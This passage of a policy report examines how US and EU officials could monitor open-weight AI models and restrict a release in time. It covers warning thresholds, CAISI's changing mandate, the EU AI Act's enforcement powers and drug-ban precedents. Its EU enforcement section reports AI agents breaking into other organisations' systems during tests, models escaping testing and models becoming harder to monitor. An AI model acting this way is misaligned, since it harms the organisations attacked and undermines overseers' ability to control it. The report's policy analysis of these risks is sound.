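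That check may also be unreliable if officials can test only the hosted model, because the published version may differ. According to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data from both stages of training for the version it intended to publish. This reduced that version's score on a difficult internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities from 90.5% to 81.0%. With such differences, officials could restrict a model that was safer than the one they had tested, or clear one that was more dangerous.

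### How early the warning must come

A slow government can compensate by setting its warning threshold further below the danger level. Let C be the capability at which an open-weight model becomes dangerous, g the monthly growth in capability, R the government's response time in months and L the open-closed lag in months. If officials monitor the best open model, they need to act when it reaches:

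C − g × R

If they monitor the best closed model, open models will take another L months to reach the same level. The threshold is then:

C − g × (R − L)

These formulas can be applied using CAISI's scale, on which the US frontier rose by an average of 57.5 points a month between August 2025 and April 2026. This example assumes that an open model is dangerous once it can solve half of a set of difficult cyber tasks. A model 400 points below this level would solve about 9% of them. The table gives the warning thresholds for the two routes, with the equivalent share of tasks solved in brackets.

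| Route | Best open model | Best closed model, 4-month lag | Best closed model, 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rulemaking | 760 points below danger (1%) | 530 points below (4%) | 300 points below (15%) |
| Prepared order | 90 points below danger (37%) | At the danger level (50%) | At the danger level (50%) |

With a prepared order, officials who monitor closed models can wait until one reaches the danger level and still act before open models catch up. With ordinary rulemaking and a four-month lag, they would have to act when the best closed model could solve only 4% of the tasks. That is about two tasks on a 41-task test, and a model could solve two or none by chance. A threshold this low would also cause many false alarms, because some models that pass it would never become dangerous.

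The formulas assume smooth growth, but new models often improve in jumps. On the Moonshot AI test, Kimi K3 scored 33.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. Assuming the tasks are equally difficult, this is a rise of about 370 points in 99 days, or roughly 114 a month. That is about twice the rate used in the table, though it is only one developer's result on its own test.

Suppose officials had set the danger level on this test at 80%, monitored only open models from Moonshot AI, and had a prepared order. At 57.5 points a month, the formula would put the warning threshold at about 70%. Kimi K3 would have scored well below that, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would have passed both the warning threshold and the danger level at once. Officials would have had only 12 of the 48 days they needed before the weights were due. Kimi K3 would have triggered a warning only if the threshold had been 33% or lower. A threshold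 based on open models should therefore be at least one plausible jump in score below the danger level, even if the government can respond quickly. Monitoring closed models as well reduces the chance of missing a jump, if they reach the capability first.

Removing dangerous training data may not slow capability gains enough to justify a higher threshold. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only a few points behind Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark, even though Moonshot AI had removed cyber data from its training data.

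### Which preparations save time

Officials can notice a capability sooner if closed developers let them test models before release. Requiring open developers to give dated notice of publication would help with particular releases. These measures would mainly start the process earlier. They can't make ordinary rulemaking fast enough, because noticing takes only 14 days in the example.

Agencies could assess models faster if they kept servers, test questions and results for earlier models ready, and practised removing safeguards from a model's predecessor. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights had been public since July, so testers could have prepared their methods on Kimi K3. They would still have needed the new weights to measure how well those methods worked on Kimi K3.1 Pro. This preparation matters most when a developer gives only a week or two of notice,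 because testing then takes up most of the available time.

When the warning comes from a closed model, preparing the decision saves far more time, because deciding takes 330 of the 404 days in the slow route. Officials can write the rule and agree on its threshold before any model reaches it, but they also need the departments involved to approve the text in advance. Otherwise, a disagreement like the one over the November rule could still delay the order for months.

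The legal power must also be in place beforehand for the order to take effect quickly. The National Law Review notes that the November rule lets BIS require a licence by telling a company that particular chips present an unacceptable risk of use in a restricted data centre. Commerce could follow this model for weights by issuing a general rule in advance, including any change needed to the exclusion for published material, and then applying it to an individual model by letter.

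## What the United States built after the 2024 recommendation

The federal government has made more progress on measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones than on anything else NTIA asked for, and the least on using such measurements to decide whether to restrict open-weight models. The table compares what NTIA asked for with what was in place at the end of 2026.

| What NTIA asked for | What exists and who runs it | What is missing |
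|---|---|---|
| Audits and transparency | CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with developers; a voluntary review of closed models by Treasury and the security agencies | A duty to submit models; tests of open-weight models before release |
| Government research | Test methods from CAISI and its parent agency; a risk study by the President's science advisers | A stated focus on what open weights add to the risk |
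| Risk portfolio with thresholds | A classified cyber threshold for closed models, set by the NSA | A public equivalent for open-weight models, in cyber or biology |
| Tracking the open-closed lag | CAISI's comparisons of US and Chinese models | Results for help with biological weapons |
| Expert staff | A small, well-regarded technical team at CAISI | A permanent director and a budget close to UK AISI's |
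| Readiness to act | The Commerce Department's export control letters | A rule written for weights that deals with the published exclusion |

### Little of it began with NTIA's advice

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute before NTIA made its recommendations. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* dates the institute to November 2023. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NTIA cited the institute's existing plan to test leading models before and after release. It also cited two other measures under Executive Order 14110, mandatory reporting by developers and a hiring drive for AI specialists. Part of NTIA's advice was to continue this work.

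President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Trump soon signed another order telling senior officials to end all of Biden's measures for regulating advanced AI models. The AI Safety Institute, which tested models under voluntary agreements and had no regulatory role, continued to operate.

Later measures had more direct causes than NTIA's report. The administration ordered tests of Chinese models as part of its competition with China, and it set up the voluntary review of frontier models after Anthropic's warning about Mythos. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for reports from developers closely matched NTIA's advice, but it also carried out a 2023 instruction from President Biden. Officials may still have drawn on NTIA's ideas in designing some of these measures.

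### A testing body with a different purpose

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network quotes his promise that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", meaning regulation in the name of national security. The centre's job was to make American AI more competitive and guard against foreign threats.

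In the autumn of 2026, CAISI got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and kept much the same tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the order that led to the change, in which President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government communications.

Under its current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is the AI industry's main government contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It also assesses foreign models for hidden vulnerabilities, tracks their adoption, and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

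Much of this is what NTIA meant by collecting and evaluating evidence. But under its mandate, the centre has no part in deciding whether to restrict a model, and its staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Staff could still use tests of closed models for early warning, but if they read the mandate strictly, they would have little reason to study the unlikely risks that NTIA wanted in its portfolio.

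The centre's own priorities are further from NTIA's. In March 2026, NIST (2026) presented five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of them is about deciding when open weights become too dangerous to publish.

### What the AI Action Plan says about open weights

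The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. It leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer and calls for the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It also gives NTIA, which had recommended both openness and monitoring, the new job of bringing together businesses and other interested groups to help smaller companies adopt open models.

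The plan separately directs CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". This has little to do with whether a model's weights help someone build a weapon, though a model that repeats propaganda may be a poor choice for an American business. The plan also gives CAISI the more relevant task of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* (Hansen, 2026) reports that in February 2026, to support this work, NIST looked for companies that could quickly set up newly released open-weight models, run them reliably and keep no record of the test data.

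CAISI was monitoring Chinese AI, and the best Chinese models mostly have open weights, so it ended up monitoring open-weight models. This gave the government detailed assessments of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Monitoring focused on China would be less useful if an American company published the most dangerous weights, which is the case where a US order could stop publication.

### Voluntary tests and secret results

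CAISI has agreements to test models from several major developers before release. Its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic began under President Biden. Executive Order 14409 added a second voluntary review in June 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected CAISI to play a meaningful role in it because the centre has much of the government's technical expertise. NTIA had asked for criteria to decide which models needed testing before their weights became public, and for the results to be published where possible. The new review's criteria are classified, and it exempts open-weight models.

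Developers' own testing doesn't make up for this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices for the particular risks of open weights and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

Much of CAISI's work is also no longer visible to the public. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, reported in June 2026 that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the order. White House officials had also made it withdraw an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI continued to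 test models internally.

The ban was not complete, since CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. Both are Chinese models, so officials may have been more concerned about publishing results for American ones. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The centre has continued to publish guidance, however, and in mid-November NIST featured the centre's new practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems.

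If the secrecy mainly affects American closed models, it hides the indicator NTIA considered most useful for predicting what open models would soon be able to do. Officials can still use the results, but outside researchers can't check them or point out that officials haven't responded to a warning.

Other government research could improve the tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models in selected areas on data that only the programme provides, so developers can't easily train on it. CAISI also has an agreement to support AI evaluation when federal agencies buy models, but this helps the government as a customer more than it helps anyone judge the risks of publishing model weights.

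### Money, staff and independence

The Associated Press puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a figure of about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

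By July 2026, a House committee had worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the centre and have it license independent auditors of AI models. Developers would have to hire an auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

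The existing team is small but strong. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November, the head of NIST was still acting as director.

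The White House has taken more control of the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported on 12 October that three of the centre's senior officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Associated Press reported in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report to the White House informally.

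Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters expected the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Moving testers closer to the people who decide would make a quick response to a warning more likely, but also make it easier to suppress an inconvenient result. Publishing test scores on a fixed schedule would reduce that danger without slowing the decision.

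### Do the assessments feed a decision rule?

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro reports the model's ability score (800 points), its lag behind the frontier and its cost. CAISI found that the model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. But the evaluation doesn't specify a score at which the government would consider a restriction, or any response that officials have planned. The centre's mandate and its list of focus areas don't either.

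The evaluation would also be a weak basis for a restriction. Only one of its nine benchmarks covered cybersecurity, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's result on it from a subset of the tasks. None of the nine tested for help with biological or chemical weapons. The design is sensible for comparing the general abilities of American and Chinese models, but officials deciding whether to stop a release would need deeper tests of the particular danger.

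A classified decision rule could exist. The NSA already sets a secret threshold for the voluntary review of closed models. The nearest public sign of a trigger for open weights is Xinhua's report that exempt models might face review after a breakthrough in their capabilities. A secret threshold could help officials act quickly, but developers couldn't take it into account when planning a release, and Congress might not know if officials had ignored it.

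The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggest that test results had little influence even when the government acted. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic had to switch it off, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. But the outcome depended mostly on a contest between advisers, cabinet members and business leaders with access to the President. Nobody in the government was legally required to ask for CAISI's advice or to follow it.

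### The administration's position on open weights

On 24 November 2026, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support for" open-weight models. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* carried the statement. Citing people familiar with the matter, it also reported that President Trump and Vice-President JD Vance had intervened in favour of reinstating Nvidia's chief executive partly because they saw him as a protector of American open-weight models.

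Some parts of federal policy do not prioritize open weights. In August, the White House left them off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

Some unnamed officials have considered restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times published in the same month. Officials who have publicly criticised open-weight developers have mainly objected to Chinese companies' conduct. Kratsios, for instance, accused Moonshot AI of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions over distillation. Hindustan Times reported that his department has discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

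The administration therefore distinguishes between open-weight models mainly by country of origin. Under NTIA's approach, the distinction would depend on capability, so an American model and a Chinese one with the same dangerous capability would cross the same threshold.

Bessent has also proposed an independent regulator that would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokerage firms that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry experts could update technical standards faster than an agency that has to make formal rules. But FINRA has power over brokers because federal law requires most of them to join. Without a similar law, an AI developer that wanted to publish its weights could stay out. Companies that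 sell closed models would also have a commercial interest in strict rules for open ones, so the board's membership would matter a great deal.

It was unclear in August whether Bessent's proposal would become part of the voluntary review or a separate project. In October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported that President Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation, which makes a regulator with compulsory membership less likely.

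### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the main new body of the autumn, on 4 October, five days after AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it. El Cronista lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research among its members, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent.

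The announcement gave the Force no powers, although its members include officials who have their own. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter gives the Force 120 days to produce recommendations, which makes them due in February 2027. The administration can then extend the work or pass it to another body.

The Force has told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. If the companies comply, incidents involving closed models could serve as early warnings. At its first meeting, the Force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study the risks. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists the study's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity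 and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability. Open weights are relevant to all of these, most obviously to control.

Clayton has said the group will review existing law and consider what Congress could do. He is a former SEC chairman and, like Bessent, has pointed to financial regulation as an example, citing how regulators and banks worked out risk models together. The legal review could address whether anyone in government can lawfully stop a developer from publishing weights, a question NTIA left aside in 2024. If that power requires an act of Congress, the February recommendations would only begin the process of creating it.

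## How the EU AI Act monitors open-weight models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act lets officials restrict a general-purpose AI model whether its weights are open or closed. The United States has no such law. Developers don't need permission under the Act to publish weights, but developers of the most capable models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and assess and reduce the risks their models pose. The Commission's AI Office checks whether they comply.

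### From the training plan to the notification

Suppose a Chinese company plans to train a language model with 2 × 10^25 operations, about as many as the largest Chinese training runs so far, and to publish the weights on Hugging Face. The Act covers foreign companies that place a model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading weights to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market, and the developer is responsible, not the repository. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

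The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, which makes it a model with systemic risk. California's law and the lapsed US reporting duty set their thresholds ten times higher, so neither would cover a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, even if its developer were American.

*Article 52* gives the company two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will. Under the guidelines, companies should estimate the compute before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. The Commission should therefore hear of the model before training begins, probably months before release.

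Under the guidelines, a company's notification should include the estimated number of operations and how the company arrived at it, but the company doesn't have to disclose whether or when it will publish the weights. This omission is strange because, according to recital 112 of the Act, early notice matters most for planned open-source releases, which are harder to bring into compliance afterwards.

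Officials also get no new notification when a developer improves a model. The guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one main training run as the same model. If Kimi K3 passed the compute threshold, Kimi K3.1 Pro would not have needed its own notification, despite its jump in hacking ability. Moonshot AI would only have had to keep its risk assessment up to date.

### Contesting the classification

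The company can argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as forecast benchmark scores, and its duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument. It can't rely on safeguards it has built or plans to build, which is sensible for open weights.

The company can also argue that its model falls short of high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. In the Commission's view, this level rises as the best models improve. A developer whose open-weight model trails the best closed models by six months could therefore have a reasonable case, even if the model were dangerous. The Commission would consider the model's benchmark scores and how far its compute exceeded the threshold. But a moving standard is a poor way to identify danger, because a model that can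 help build a weapon remains just as dangerous after a better model is released.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, for example one trained by distillation with less than 10^25 operations. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include number of parameters, training data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. That presumption works for a hosted service but could miss a popular open model, because people who download weights don't have to register. In that case, officials would have to rely on capability tests or find another measure of use.

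The duties start when the Commission informs the developer of the designation. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

### Which duties open-source models escape

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU. Open-source developers do not have to keep the technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data.

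The exemption ends when a model is classified as having systemic risk. All the ordinary duties then apply, and Article 55 adds four more. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 8* (2024) that the evaluation must take place particularly before the model first goes on the market. This timing is essential for open-weight models.

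Many models that people call open source don't qualify for the exemption. Under the guidelines, the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires large companies to obtain a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, require this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The developer may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

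A developer might try to avoid the Act by excluding the EU in its licence. Under the guidelines, a clear exclusion works only when another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, and that company then becomes responsible for the model. But a licence clause doesn't stop anyone in Europe from downloading the weights, and a small company that inherited the duties would know much less about the model than the developer.

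### Who is responsible for a modified model

A person or company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider, the Act's term for the responsible party, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which would be about 6.7 × 10^24 operations for the example model. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations.

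Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so someone who publishes a version without them would normally not meet the compute test, even though this may be the most dangerous modification. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the change significantly increased systemic risk. It would also have to find the person, who may have published anonymously.

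The original developer is therefore the only party the Commission can reliably hold to account, and the best time to reduce misuse is before release.

### What the Code of Practice asks before release

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They define risk levels in advance, based on what a model can do, and may release the model only if they judge its risk acceptable.

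Little of the chapter is specifically about open weights, but several of its measures affect them. Safeguards have to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and developers must take account of how they will release the model. One suggested safeguard is to keep the weights private at first and widen access in stages. Signatories must protect the weights against theft until they publish or securely delete them. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code puts more emphasis on safeguards and documentation before release because developers can't easily monitor misuse of open weights.

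Taken literally, the requirement that safeguards withstand fine-tuning could stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model, because current safeguards don't meet it. But developers set their own levels of acceptable risk, so the Code doesn't guarantee that they will all withhold equally dangerous models.

The Code also gives officials little time to disagree. A signatory must send the AI Office a report on the model and its risks by the time it releases the model, though in some cases it can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The report could arrive on the day the weights become public, as California's transparency report can. If the developer first offers the model as a service, the AI Office should at least have a report before the developer releases the weights.

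Signatories of the code of practice include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta declined to sign, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance another way.

### The Commission's powers

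Articles 90 to 93 give the Commission a series of increasingly forceful powers.

| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Act on an alert from the scientific panel | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk |
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | Information is insufficient, or it wants to investigate systemic risk |
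| 93 | Require compliance or mitigation, or have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; mitigation also requires a serious, substantiated concern from an evaluation |

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission has set up a confidential tool for whistleblowers, through which it could learn of a dangerous model that a developer hadn't reported.

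The European Commission's power to evaluate models solves some of the problems that CAISI and UK AISI face. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to model weights, source code and anything else the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't see the test questions. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

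The same regulation gives the EU its fastest way to stop a release. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings to fine the developer. Such an order could in principle keep weights private while officials finish their tests.

Some legal doubts remain about how well this would work. The Commission needs initial evidence that the developer has infringed the Act, not just that the model is dangerous. It could argue that publishing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards breaches the duty to mitigate systemic risk, but a developer that had followed the Code would have a good defence. A developer might also challenge the power itself. The regulation rests mainly on two articles of the Act that let the Commission set detailed rules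 for evaluations and fines, and neither article plainly covers emergency bans.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers models before their release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But its notification duty can apply before training is finished, and the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the main training run. The Commission's reading fits the Act as a whole better, because a duty to test before release would mean little if officials could check compliance only afterwards. Until a court confirms that reading, a developer could resist an order received just before publishing the weights.

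### What recall can mean for downloaded weights

The Act defines recall only for AI systems, as a measure to have a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled. The developer of a closed model can achieve much the same by switching it off. If the weights are public, the developer can delete its own download pages, stop offering the model as a service, ask other sites to remove copies and warn the customers it knows about, but it can't delete files from other people's computers.

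Article 93 applies to model providers, so the Commission couldn't use it to order everyone who had downloaded the weights to delete them. A recall could still persuade banks, hospitals and software companies to stop using the model, because they would worry about their own legal position. This would help if the model were unreliable or insecure. If the danger were that criminals would use the model to attack others, a recall wouldn't stop them from using the copies they already had.

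An agreement before release would be more useful. Under Article 93, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. For example, a developer planning to release an open-weight model could commit to offering it only as a hosted service for six months while officials tested it. Breaking that commitment could lead to a fine.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Rhein-Zeitung reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A company with turnover below €500 million therefore faces a fine of at most €15 million, which might not deter a well-funded developer. The Commission could also struggle to collect from a foreign company with no assets in Europe.

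### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that roughly 10 companies with the most advanced models received safety questions and roughly 20 received questions about copyright and training data, according to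 TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

It is slightly unclear how binding these requests were. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says that companies needn't answer a "simple" request about an AI system, but that requests to developers of general-purpose models are legally binding. The Act supports this, since Article 101 lets the Commission fine these developers for failing to comply with a request under Article 91.

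The next requests concerned closed models. In July, before the incidents became public, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 6 November, the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, partly because the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

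The incidents have already made it a practical question whether the Act covers unreleased models. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises this question about models that escape from testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The answer will also affect open-weight models, because restrictions must come before release to be effective.

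The Commission's requests also went to Chinese companies, but it is unclear how far these companies comply. TVN24 and Rhein-Zeitung report that Virkkunen confirmed the requests, but neither names the Chinese recipients, which may have received the copyright questions, the safety questions or both. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was studying the replies, but did not describe any Chinese company's answer. There is no clear public evidence that a Chinese developer has notified the Commission of a model with systemic risk. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of such models. A complete list would show which Chinese models the Commission recognises as posing systemic risk.

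As far as public reports show, by late November the Commission had questioned developers of general-purpose models but had not imposed any fine or restriction. Virkkunen told ECO that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations could follow. The Commission already had the power to evaluate and restrict models when Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, so the release was an early opportunity to go further. No EU order prevented the release. The model may not have warranted one, but outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office examined it.

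Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, urge the EU to use all its powers if necessary, up to removing models from the market. They also note that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. A developer that underestimates its compute might never notify the Commission, so the groups want officials to be able to check compute and test results independently. Independent checks are especially important for foreign developers, whose data centres the Commission can't easily inspect.

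### Monitor-first approach or standing regulation?

The Act makes monitoring part of standing regulation. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report incidents, even if nobody has shown that open weights cause serious harm. NTIA would have encouraged much of this work, but wanted significant evidence of risk before the government limited access to weights.

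The Act is much closer to the monitor-first approach on the narrower question of whether a developer may publish. A developer that has met its duties can publish without approval, and the Commission can intervene if it finds a serious risk. Compared with the US government, the Commission has clearer powers and a legal right to test models, including with their safeguards removed.

Neither the Act nor the Code sets a threshold for restricting open weights. The 10^25 figure only determines which developers have duties. Officials and developers could dispute for months whether a concern about systemic risk meets the legal standard of "serious and substantiated", and each developer sets its own risk levels under the Code. The Commission could make the standard more predictable by stating publicly which test results would normally lead it to seek a delay in releasing weights.

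The AI Office could also use the early notification to ask every developer that notified it whether and when it planned to publish the weights, so that officials could schedule tests before the release. If the AI Office needed 34 days to assess a model and act, as in the earlier example of a prepared order, a developer would have to give it a nearly finished model about five weeks before publication. The Act sets no minimum period between access and publication, so officials would have to ask for access early and set a deadline that left them enough time.

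## Precedents for watching first and restricting later

Neither the United States nor the EU has yet restricted an open-weight model because monitoring showed it to be dangerous, so the best evidence of what happens after a warning comes from other fields. US drug law, bank regulation, virus research and the protection of the ozone layer all involve some version of watching first and restricting later. By contrast, the US government restricted encryption exports first and relaxed the rules as foreign products spread.

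### Temporary bans on new drugs

Chemists can slightly alter a banned drug to make one the law doesn't cover. According to Drug Policy Facts, concern about such drugs led Congress to create a faster way to ban them. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority and criteria for classification of substances*, the Attorney General can temporarily place a drug in Schedule I, the most restrictive category, to avoid "imminent hazards to public safety". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary scheduling* gives this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which also tracks drug seizures and abuse.

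Before an ordinary scheduling decision, officials consider eight factors, obtain a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department, and offer a hearing. For a temporary ban, the DEA considers only three factors: the pattern of abuse, its scale and significance, and the risk to public health. It must publish its intention and wait at least 30 days before imposing the ban. The ban expires after two years, but the government can extend it by up to a year if it has started the process for a permanent one.

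The DEA has used its power to ban drugs temporarily quickly, but usually after a drug was already on sale. In November 2010, it announced that it would ban five synthetic cannabinoids, sold under names such as Spice and K2. The ban took effect 97 days later, and manufacturers switched to other compounds. In February 2018, the DEA temporarily banned a whole class of fentanyl-related substances, 39 days after giving notice. Congress extended that ban several times and made it permanent in 2025.

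Advance notice also gives opponents time to organise. In 2016, the DEA announced plans to temporarily ban the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that some people use to treat pain. It withdrew the plans six weeks later, after protests from users and members of Congress.

The procedure would work less well for model weights. Its three factors mostly concern abuse that has already begun. That delay is tolerable for drugs because users consume them and dealers need new supplies, which police can seize. But model weights are not used up, and 30 days' public notice of a ban would give people time to download them.

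### Extra capital for banks

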